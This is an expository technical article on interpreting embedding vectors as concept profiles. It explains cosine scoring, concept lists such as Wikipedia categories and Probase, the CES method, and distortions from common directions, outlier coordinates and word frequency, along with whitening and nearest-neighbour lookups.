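# Reading concepts out of embedding vectors and measuring how concentrated the readouts are

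## Embeddings, concept lists and concept profiles

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a text, an image or a part of one. Models produce their output by comparing these vectors, adding them and multiplying them by other tables of numbers. A person cannot tell from a row of several hundred decimals that it stands for a turtle, or that the model places turtles among the reptiles. Researchers have therefore developed several methods for translating an embedding into human concepts, with a score for each concept. Some translations put nearly all of the weight on two or three concepts, while others spread it over hundreds. It is not obvious how much of this difference comes from the embedding and how much from the method.

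### What an embedding represents

In the simplest case, every word in a vocabulary has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two methods for learning such vectors from raw text, now known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to predict the words that appear near it, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. In a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained vectors of 300 numbers each for a vocabulary of 692,000 words, using a billion words of news.

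Other models give one vector to a whole text. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) mostly uses a model, derived from the language model RoBERTa, that turns any sentence into a vector of 768 numbers.

A language model also produces vectors while it runs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, based partly on the other tokens. The vector at one token after one layer is called an activation. So "bank" gets different activations beside "river" than beside "loan". In the 200-million-parameter model examined in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), each activation has 1,280 numbers. A 12-layer model produces 1,200 activations for a 100-token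 text, and the choice among them matters. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), studies found sentiment easiest to read from the middle layers and harder to read towards the last ones.

### Length, dot product and cosine similarity

Let x and y be two vectors with d coordinates each. Their dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

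x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

The length of x is the square root of its dot product with itself, ‖x‖ = √(x · x). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

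The vectors x = (3, 4), y = (4, 3) and z = (−4, 3) each have length 5. The dot product of x and y is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product of x and z is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. Doubling y to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with x to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product.

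Word2vec uses both the dot product and the cosine. During training, skip-gram makes the probability of a neighbouring word proportional to the exponential of the dot product between a vector for the word and a vector for the neighbour. After training, people search the space by cosine. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", Mikolov and colleagues computed biggest − big + small and looked for the word vector with the highest cosine to the result, excluding the three words in the question. With well-trained vectors, this gives "smallest". Their best-known example of the same arithmetic is king − man + woman, which is closest to "queen".

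### Why a concept is a direction and not a coordinate

The individual coordinates of an embedding usually don't have meanings of their own, such as size for the 17th and danger for the 203rd. Replacing every vector (p, q) in the example by (0.6p + 0.8q, −0.8p + 0.6q) rotates the vectors, so x becomes (5, 0) and y becomes (4.8, −1.4). The lengths are still 5, the dot product is still 24 and the cosine is still 0.96, but x, which had two coordinates of similar size, now has everything in the first. If all that matters about a set of vectors is how they lie relative to one another, the individual coordinates only reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

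Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, makes this argument for word2vec and related models. Their training objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors, so any invertible transformation of the word vectors leaves it unchanged if the neighbour vectors are transformed to compensate. Only rotations and reflections preserve the cosines between words, so the objective alone does not determine even the cosines. Zobnin trained the same model twice on the Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each coordinate. The two runs had little in common in the raw coordinates, but the leading coordinates matched well after he rotated each space to its principal axes, the directions along which the word vectors vary most. He also proved that rotation can move interpretability from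 some coordinates to others but cannot increase the average, using a measure that scores a coordinate higher when it gives similar values to similar words.

The same expectation holds for transformers, because every component that reads from or writes to the running vector does so through a matrix, which could absorb a change of axes without affecting the output. A strong feature should therefore spread over all coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each, or under 3% when d is 1,280. Elhage and colleagues found instead that a typical layer of their model had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values. They ruled out several explanations and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later supported this explanation with a small model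 of 12 million parameters, in which the special coordinates did not appear when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Some coordinates therefore do stand out in practice, but an effect of the training algorithm is no reason to expect them to represent human concepts.

If a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, it still does after the space is rotated. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives positive sentiment as an example: the words that express it may well lie close together even though no single coordinate describes it. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form, in which all the features that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the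 days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. If the seven days lay evenly on such a circle, a score along Tuesday's direction would be 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. Many cases support the weak form, from sentiment to the latitude of places, but evidence that one concept is a direction does not show that another is. Even the success of word arithmetic depends on the test. Vectors from GloVe, another method for fixed word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one set and under 30% in a broader one.

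### Where concept lists come from

Every method that reports concepts needs a fixed list of them. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) counts any notion that natural language can describe as a concept, and adds that the choice of concepts depends on the task. For a pedestrian detector, for example, the list would include body parts. Nobody can list every notion, so people take their lists from existing sources.

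One source is a taxonomy, a network of "is a" relations. Microsoft's *Probase* contains about 2.65 million concepts, which a program extracted from 1.68 billion web pages; WordNet, a well-known lexical database, has 25,229 by the same count. Human judges who checked samples from 40 of the Probase concepts found 92.8% of the relations correct on average, so roughly one in fourteen was wrong. The public release derived from it is larger still: Netzschleuder's *Microsoft Concept Graph* page counts 5,376,526 concepts and 12,501,527 instances of them. Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019), in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, cut this release down to something usable. They scored each pair of an instance i and a concept c by

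rep(i, c) = P(c | i) · P(i | c),

which is high only when the instance calls up the concept and the concept calls up the instance. This favours the middle of the taxonomy, "frog" for a wood frog and not "animal" or something narrower. They then kept the concepts with at least 100 sufficiently representative instances. That left 637, or about one in 8,400.

Simhi and Markovitch used Wikipedia's categories, which have the advantage of being arranged in levels. There are 37 categories (such as Mathematics and Health) one step below the root, 706 two steps below, and 3,467 three steps below. They represented each category by a concept vector, which they got by running the category's name through the same model that embeds the texts. They can also grow a list to suit a given set of texts. They start from the 37 categories, find the one that scores highest for those texts, add its best subcategories,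 and repeat until the list reaches the desired size.

Psychologists get lists by asking people. For *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013), 123 volunteers typed in properties of everyday things, with 30 people for each of 638 things. For "turtle", 23 of the 30 wrote that it has a shell, 10 that it is a reptile and 8 that it is green. The norms call the things "concepts", but the properties can serve equally well as a concept list for reading embeddings, and the counts provide graded labels. English collections of this kind are small compared with a web taxonomy. The ones tabulated in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* range from 64 objects to 1,808 words.

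The last source is the model's own vocabulary. A language model ends in a matrix with one row per token, which turns its final activation into a score for every possible next token. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) treats these rows as labelled concept directions, arguing that most concepts can be expressed in a single token, such as "yellow" or "metallic". *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), which studies how language models take in images, argues that readouts from the output rows may reflect meaning that the language model added during processing, so it compares image vectors with the table of input vectors instead. *LatentLens* (2026) takes its reference vectors from words in context. It runs 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions, such as "the door of a pickup truck", through a language model and stores up to 20 activations per token at each of eight layers.

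Whatever the source of its concept list, a method cannot return a concept that is missing from the list. Simhi and Markovitch tested their method only on sorting texts by topic, because their categories lack the concepts needed for sentiment. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", their method returned Viruses, Disease outbreaks and Virus taxonomy, all from the third level or below. If the list had stopped at the first level, the closest concept would have been Health. Requiring a minimum number of mentions can also exclude concepts. The CSLB norms keep any property that at least two people mention, so they include a turtle's flippers, which four people mentioned. The McRae norms, an older and widely used set, required five people, which would have excluded the flippers.

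A badly chosen concept can also hide information that the embedding holds. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, they were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they used the concepts "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move. Someone whose concept list contained only the colours would have concluded that the network represents the board poorly.

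### One score per concept

Given an embedding x with d coordinates and a list of n concepts, a method returns n scores, s₁ to s_n. Together they form the concept profile of x. Any rule that produces such scores is a readout, and many readouts have the form

s = Wx + b,

where W is a matrix with one row per concept and b holds one constant per concept. The score of concept i is the dot product of row i with the embedding, plus the constant: sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ.

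Cosine scoring fits this form when the embedding x and all the concept vectors are scaled to length 1, the concept vectors are the rows of W, and b is zero. Each dot product is then a cosine. Simhi and Markovitch compute their profiles this way, as a single matrix multiplication. In the earlier example, x scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). If "reptile" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "food" (1, 0) and "vehicle" (−0.8, 0.6), their scores are 0.96, 0.6 and 0. If x had some other length, each score would be the cosine multiplied by that length, so the order of the concepts would stay the same.

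A learned readout uses labelled examples to find the W and b whose scores best predict which embeddings belong to which concept. Unlike in cosine scoring, where the concept vectors fix the rows in advance, the row for "food" need not resemble the vector of the word "food". If many animals that are not food lie near that vector, training can give the row (4, −5) and the constant −1, which lowers the score for x from 0.6 to −2.6.

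The two kinds of row are different objects, even though both are lists of d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by considering changes to the coordinates of the whole space. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every vector turns the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) into (6, 4) and (−8, 3), which changes their cosine from 0 to −0.58. If the first number in a learned row is halved to compensate, the row gives every embedding the same score as before. Learned scores can thus be preserved under any invertible linear change of coordinates, while cosines are preserved only under rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

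Some readouts are nonlinear. Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained a three-layer network that transforms the embedding before scoring the concepts, and passed each score through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. The output is still one number per concept, so it can be compared with a cosine profile, as they did for the word "listening" over their 637 concepts. Many concepts, including "filling" and "personality", had substantial scores in the cosine profile, while the network scored most concepts close to zero.

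A small invented case shows the contrast in numbers. Here are two profiles for the word "turtle" over the same five concepts, rescaled so that the weights in each are non-negative and sum to one, which makes them normalised profiles:

| Concept | Sharp profile | Diffuse profile |
|---|---|---|
| reptile | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| animal | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| food | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| vehicle | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| furniture | 0.01 | 0.15 |

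Both profiles rank the concepts in the same order, so their top two concepts are the same. The sharp profile puts 94% of its weight on those two, compared with 50% in the diffuse one. How concentrated a profile is and whether it is right are separate questions. Swapping the weights of "reptile" and "furniture" in the sharp profile would make it clearly wrong but leave its concentration unchanged. The weights alone are enough to compute concentration, but finding out whether a turtle is a reptile, or whether the model represents it as one, requires evidence from outside the profile.

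## Scoring concepts by cosine similarity

Cosine scoring needs one vector per concept, in the same space as the embedding. Given these vectors, computing a profile takes a single matrix multiplication and no training. Comparison by angle is older than learned embeddings. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces it to document search in the 1970s, where it let two documents with the same mix of words count as similar even when one was much longer. The meaning of the scores depends on how the concept vectors were made and on features of the embedding space unrelated to concepts.

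### Building a concept vector

The simplest way to get a vector for a concept is to embed its name. With fixed word vectors, the vector for "reptile" represents the concept of reptiles. A text model accepts any phrase, so the user has to choose the wording. Simhi and Markovitch mostly used category names alone, and found that adding two subcategories, as in "X such as Y and Z", made little difference. Names can also produce misleading matches. Given "FC Barcelona", their main model returned Teams, Sport by city and Saints, perhaps because some sports teams are called Saints.

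Another way to represent a concept is to average the vectors of examples, such as "turtle", "snake" and "lizard" for reptiles. Suppose each example's vector is the sum of a part that all the examples share and an individual part, and the individual parts are unrelated. Averaging n examples leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the individual parts to about 1/√n of their size, or a fifth with 25 examples. But the shared part includes everything the examples have in common, so the average for reptiles also reflects that they are animals and that the words for them are nouns.

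Subtracting the vectors of words at opposite ends of a scale cancels what they share. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018; journal version *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, 2022) used this to place things on scales such as size or danger. For size, the method uses three "small" words (small, little, tiny) and three "large" words (large, big, huge). It subtracts each "small" vector from each "large" vector and averages the nine differences. An animal's score is the dot product of its vector with this average.

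An invented two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction matters. The first coordinate measures how often people discuss a thing's size, and the second measures how large it is. In this example, "big" is (3, 1), "small" is (3, −1), "whale" is (1, 1.5) and "mouse" is (3, −0.5). The cosine similarity to "big" is 0.88 for "mouse" but only 0.79 for "whale", because "mouse" and "big" share a large first coordinate. The difference big − small is (0, 2), and its dot product is 3 with "whale" and −1 with "mouse".

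The preprint's results on real vectors follow the same pattern. Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors and 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, and had 25 people rate the items in each. The correlations between the projections and the average ratings ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities, with a median of 0.47. When they projected onto the "more" pole alone (the average of large, big and huge, for example), the median fell to 0.18, and with the "less" pole alone it was 0. Plain cosine similarity to either pole did even worse, so the most obvious way to score an animal for size, by its cosine with "large", works poorly.

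Many concepts, such as "reptile", have no opposite. One can instead subtract the average of things that are not reptiles, but the resulting vector depends on which things are chosen. Subtracting furniture gives a vector that mostly separates animals from objects, while subtracting other animals gives one closer to the intended concept.

### CES, a worked-out case from 2022

Simhi and Markovitch's method is called CES, for Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces. It has three ingredients: a model f that turns text into vectors, a list of concepts c₁ to c_n, and a function τ that gives a piece of text for each concept. The concept vectors are ĉᵢ = f(τ(cᵢ)), and the profile of an embedding x is

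CES(x) = (sim(x, ĉ₁), …, sim(x, ĉ_n)).

When sim is the cosine and all vectors have length 1, the concept scores are the product Wx from the previous section. The procedure requires no access to the model's internals.

The concepts are the Wikipedia categories from the previous section. Most experiments used a list of 768 concepts, which an algorithm built up step by step to suit the texts. At each step, the algorithm adds a fixed percentage of the top-scoring concept's subcategories, giving priority to those that resemble their siblings because Wikipedia does not label the links between categories. The parent category stays on the list by default. If the texts have class labels, the algorithm also favours splitting concepts that score highest for texts from different classes, because this helps to tell the classes apart.

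Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the profiles preserve the content of the embeddings by training one topic classifier on the original vectors and another on the profiles, then counting how often the two gave the same answer. This is stricter than comparing accuracies, since two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time and still agree on only 60% of the texts. They ran the test with random forests (collections of decision trees) and with a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training texts. On 20 Newsgroup, the worst case, the random forest trained on profiles was 11.6 points less accurate than the one trained on the original vectors. The loss was between 0.8 and 3.6 points on five of the other six datasets, and there was no loss on R8.

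High agreement does not show that the concept names are right. Simhi and Markovitch point out that attaching a random English word to each coordinate of the original embedding would give perfect agreement, because the numbers would be the same. They therefore had three graduate students choose between two possible classes for each text after seeing only its top three concepts, and took the majority answer. The test covered four datasets with 20 texts each (17 for Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts).

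| Dataset | Profile and embedding agree, random forest | Profile and embedding agree, nearest neighbours | People and random forest agree | People and nearest centroid agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AG News | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| R8 | 0.87 | 0.92 | – | – |
| DBpedia 14 | 0.85 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Ohsumed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Yahoo | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
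| 20 Newsgroup | 0.61 | 0.82 | – | – |

The nearest-centroid classifier in the last column averages the training embeddings of each class and assigns a text to the class with the closest average. The classifier on the original embeddings had misclassified half of the texts in each set (seven of the 17 for Ohsumed). Someone who always named the true class would therefore agree with it only about half the time, so agreement of 0.80 or 0.85 means that the three concepts also conveyed many of its mistakes. The samples are tiny, though. An agreement of 0.65 on Yahoo is 13 texts out of 20, which coin flips would match or beat about 13% of the time. The concepts shown to the students also came from a list that a selection step had cut to its top fifth.

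When language models replaced the students, CES beat methods that name individual coordinates in all but two comparisons. That fits the earlier point that single coordinates usually have no human meaning. Later work has changed several parts of this design. LatentLens, for example, replaces the category names with stored activations of words in context, and much of the research on activations now builds concept vectors by subtraction. Researchers have also examined the use of cosine more closely, and most of the faults they have found would affect CES if it were applied to an unsuitable model.

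### The common direction

In many models, nearly all embeddings share a large component, called the common direction. Suppose an embedding is x = (3, 1, 0.2) and two concept vectors are A = (3, 1, 0) and B = (3, 0, 1). Without the shared first coordinate, x is very similar to A and hardly similar to B. With it, the cosines are 0.998 for A and 0.918 for B. Both are high because the shared coordinate contributes 9 to each dot product, x · A = 9 + 1 = 10 and x · B = 9 + 0.2 = 9.2.

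If the mean of the model's embeddings is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves x = (0, 1, 0.2), A = (0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1), and the cosines of x with A and B become 0.981 and 0.196. Dividing each pair of scores by its sum gives a profile of 52% and 48% before the subtraction and 83% and 17% after it. The same embedding and concepts can therefore produce a diffuse profile or a fairly sharp one, depending on whether the mean is subtracted.

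The common direction can also distort the ranking of concepts. After the mean is subtracted, the vector C = (3, 0, 0.1) points in the same direction as B, but before subtraction its cosine with x is 0.948, compared with 0.918 for B. C's distinctive part is smaller, so a larger share of C lies along the common direction. A concept whose vector has a small distinctive part can therefore outrank one with a larger distinctive part for almost any text.

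The strength of the effect differs between models. Simhi and Markovitch compared "FC Barcelona" with "Miami Dolphins" and with "politics in Spain". Their main model gave cosines of 0.40 for the first comparison and 0.30 for the second, while another sentence model, ST5, gave 0.79 and 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 would be a very close match in their main model, but in ST5 it is the lower score of two loose matches. A raw cosine therefore means little unless we know what unrelated texts score in the same model.

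### A few very large coordinates

The shared component is sometimes concentrated in very few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so one can compute each coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four early transformer models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), all with 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random tokens had an average cosine of 0.885, and a single coordinate accounted for 76% of it. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6%. The fixed word vectors of word2vec and GloVe had averages of 0.13 and 0.10, with no dominant coordinate.

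A coordinate that is large but nearly constant across vectors raises all the cosines, and the differences between them come from the other coordinates. A large coordinate that varies a lot determines which vectors look similar. For example, suppose we have already subtracted the mean and x = (4, 1, 0.2), A = (−4, 1, 0) and B = (4, 0, 1). On the last two coordinates, x is closer to A than to B, but its cosine is −0.88 with A and 0.95 with B.

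Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity by deleting the ones that contributed most and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT's second-to-last layer, deleting one of the 768 coordinates was enough that the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the originals. After three deletions, the new cosines explained 23% of the variance in GPT-2's last layer and 99% in word2vec. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero inside the models and measured how much the predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer.

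Simhi and Markovitch used CES to track the ranks of several concepts across the layers of BERT and GPT-2, averaging the activations at each layer for the text "Government". In one of the models, Transport, Medicine and Corruption rose from low ranks to the top three at the last layer. Simhi and Markovitch read this as a record of how the model processes the text. But a handful of coordinates dominate the cosines in the last layers of both models, and they may account for part of the change in ranks.

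### Word frequency

Cosines also depend on how often a word occurred in the training data. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each pair, the researchers computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors, and a cut-off of 0.8 best reproduced the experts' labels. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off. Frequent words often have more senses, but the effect remained when they controlled for the number of senses, and it also appeared for pairs of different words.

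Zhou and colleagues explain this geometrically, arguing that the activations of a frequent word spread over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, they collected ten occurrences and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. This radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A ball of radius r centred at distance D from the origin spans an angle of arcsin(r/D) on each side of its centre, as seen from the origin. With D = 10, the two most widely separated directions in the ball have a cosine of 0.82 if r = 3 and 0.5 if r = 5. Any two occurrences of a word with r = 3 would therefore pass the 0.8 cut-off, while some pairs for a word with r = 5 could fail even if the meaning were identical. How many fail depends on where the vectors lie in the ball, and Zhou and colleagues note that their two-dimensional argument does not settle this.

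Differences between scores in a concept profile could therefore partly reflect how common the concepts' names are. "Health", for example, is a common word, while "virus taxonomy" is a rare phrase. A simple correction for frequency helps little. When Zhou and colleagues used the cosine to predict human similarity ratings, adding frequency raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later correction that discounts each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that it resolves the underestimation. Fixed word vectors have a related problem. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), words of similar frequency are closer than their meanings warrant, and some words, known as hubs, are close to many others.

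### When training does not determine the cosines

The cosines discussed so far are well defined but hard to interpret. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some training objectives do not determine the cosines at all. Its example is a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

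Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user has vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 changes the items to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user to (0.2, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98. For a general factor s, the cosine is (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), so a suitable s gives any value between −1 and 1. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it has the same value for all of these solutions.

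Whether the freedom exists depends on the penalty that training puts on large numbers. Let X be the table of which user consumed which item, with the rows of B as item vectors and the rows of XA as user vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme solution, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item, yet the recommendations are the same as in all the other solutions. The second objective penalizes users and items separately. Once the two are in balance, enlarging a coordinate for the items adds more to the penalty than shrinking it for the users removes, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines measure similarity well.

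Their proof covers linear models of this kind. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training applies different penalties to different layers, but they have not demonstrated this. Zobnin showed that word2vec's objective has the same freedom, but the cosines between its word vectors correlate well with human similarity ratings. A model with this freedom can therefore still produce meaningful cosines, though the proof shows that this is not guaranteed.

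In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies that this problem does not apply to models that compute cosines during training if the objective forces every item vector to have length 1. The rescaled solutions are then no longer allowed, because rescaling changes the lengths. His examples are CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and the sentence-transformers family, which includes Simhi and Markovitch's main model. Scaling vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary factor has already affected their directions. We therefore cannot tell whether a commercial service's cosines are well determined just because it returns vectors of length 1.

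Bouhsine's proof has a small gap, because requiring every item to have length 1 does not by itself fix the cosines. For example, if the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) are scaled to length 1, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 preserves their lengths but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, because that item's length would become √1.5. The conclusion should still hold for thousands of items pointing in many directions. Nothing similar fixes the cosines between activations inside a language model, because the training objective concerns the predicted words and not those cosines.

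### Centring, removing components and whitening

Several corrections change the embeddings before the cosine is computed. One is centring, which subtracts the average embedding m of some sample from x and from every concept vector, as in the example with A and B. Centring assumes that the average contains nothing of interest. If the sample consists of medical texts, the average contains medicine, and subtracting it makes the texts easier to tell apart but hides that they are medical. Short category names and full sentences may also have different averages, in which case a single m does not fit both.

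Removing top components goes further. After centring, one finds the directions u₁, u₂, … along which the sample varies most, and subtracts the first k of them:

x′ = x − (x · u₁)u₁ − … − (x · u_k)u_k.

This assumes that the strongest variation is a nuisance, such as a word's position or frequency. In a sample that is half sport and half politics, the strongest variation could just as well be the topic.

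Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a coordinate with huge values affects the cosine about as much as any of the other 767. This suits the problem that Timkey and van Schijndel found, which lies in individual coordinates. After standardising, the cosines matched human similarity ratings more closely, and the later layers no longer seemed to lose quality.

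Whitening does the same for all directions, including those that do not line up with a coordinate. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the sample, which records how the coordinates vary together, whitening replaces x by Σ^(−1/2)(x − m). Every direction then has variance 1, and the dot product between two whitened vectors is

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m).

This expression also removes the ambiguity that Steck and colleagues describe. Multiplying all embeddings by an invertible matrix M changes the covariance to MΣMᵀ, and M cancels out. In the example with the factor of 10, the first coordinate's standard deviation also grows tenfold, and whitening divides out the factor. Like the scores from the learned readouts in the previous section, whitened cosines stay the same under any such change of coordinates, provided that the sample and the concept vectors undergo the same change.

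Whitening relies on the strong assumption that a direction's variance has no bearing on its importance. It multiplies a direction with variance 0.01 by 10 and one with variance 100 by 0.1, so the low-variance direction grows a hundredfold relative to the high-variance one. If the low-variance direction holds a subtle distinction, whitening makes it easier to detect, but if it holds only noise, whitening amplifies the noise just as much.

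The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate. For 768 coordinates it has 295,296 distinct entries, so a small sample estimates it poorly, especially in the directions with the least variance, which whitening enlarges most. Discriminant analysis, one of the learned readouts, also rescales by a covariance matrix but uses labels to compute it.

### Where concept vectors lie

Removing strong directions and enlarging weak ones makes sense if the concepts lie mostly in the weak ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) examined this in *Concepts Whisper*, using 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They built a vector for each of 27 word-level concepts by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words. They then ordered the directions of the space by how much the rows of the model's output matrix, one per token, vary along them.

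On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay outside the highest-variance directions that together account for 93% of the variance. Random vectors also lie mostly in low-variance directions. For example, if one direction out of 1,000 holds half of the variance, a random vector has only about a thousandth of its squared length there. For random vectors, half of the squared length lay outside the directions that account for the first 76% of the variance. The concept vectors therefore did lie more in low-variance directions than random vectors, but the difference was smaller than the 93% figure alone suggests.

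Acharya and colleagues also used a summary score that is negative when a vector favours weak directions. The score averaged −0.28 for the concept vectors and was negative in all 17 models. Random directions of the same length reproduced roughly 70% of this effect, leaving an average gap of −0.08. Concept vectors favoured weak directions more than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

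Subtraction might itself produce this result, because it cancels strong components that the paired words share. So Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with learned readouts and with features from sparse autoencoders (explained in a later section). The scores were again negative, between −0.17 and −0.28. But random vectors score between −0.16 and −0.28 across the 17 models, so these checks alone do not show that the concepts lie further out than random vectors do.

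Concept vectors computed from the output matrix show the opposite pattern. In the four models that Acharya and colleagues tested, differences between the output rows of paired words leaned towards the strong directions, with an average score of about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. The same pair of words can therefore give concept vectors in different parts of the space, depending on whether one subtracts activations or output rows.

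The finding gives the corrections qualified support. It fits earlier reports that whitening improves sentence embeddings, and it suggests that removing a few top components removes little word-level meaning in most of these models. Keeping only the top components, as people often do to compress or plot embeddings, would risk losing more. But the finding concerns the variance of the output matrix, whereas whitening normally uses the variance of the embeddings, and the two may differ. All the concepts tested could also be expressed by a pair of words, so the result may not extend to concepts like honesty or sarcasm.

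Acharya and colleagues tested whether a form of whitening helps transfer concept vectors from one language to another. Whitening with the real directions of the output matrix beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with random directions and the same set of variances beat it in 51.0%.

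## Describing a vector by its nearest neighbours

Given a profile of several hundred cosines, most people look only at the few labels with the highest scores, as Simhi and Markovitch's students did with the top three concepts. If only those labels are needed, the reference vectors can be any vectors with labels, such as those for every token in a vocabulary or for millions of words from captions, rather than vectors for a chosen list of concepts.

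### The lookup and what it discards

Let h be the embedding to describe, and let r₁ to r_N be reference vectors, each with a label. A nearest-neighbour lookup has three steps:

1. Compute a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every reference, where f is usually the cosine or the dot product.
2. Keep the k references with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

A list of the k nearest neighbours leaves out every score below rank k. Suppose one embedding has cosines of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59 with "turtle", "tortoise" and "lizard", and at most 0.15 with everything else. A second embedding has the same three scores, followed by 0.58 for "pebble" and hundreds of others just below. With k = 3 the two lists are identical, although the second embedding is barely more similar to "lizard" than to "pebble". The omitted scores are also needed to calculate the share of weight in the top k, one measure of concentration.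 Similarly, a list of the five nearest words to "listening" would not show that its cosine profile is diffuse, as Schwarzenberg and colleagues found.

A lookup also returns k labels when none of them fits. If several million references pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates, their cosines with a random vector would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, but the highest would be about 0.08. It is hard to exclude such matches by setting a minimum cosine, because meaningful labels can have cosines this low. In early experiments for *LatentLens*, the researchers found many meaningful words among a model's input embeddings at cosines between 0.07 and 0.15.

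Keeping the scores can still reveal differences that the labels alone would hide. In two of the models that the same researchers studied, the best cosines at layer 16 formed two groups, one around 0.15 to 0.2 and the other around 0.35 to 0.4. The lower group might come from background or other parts of the image with little content.

### Three sets of reference vectors

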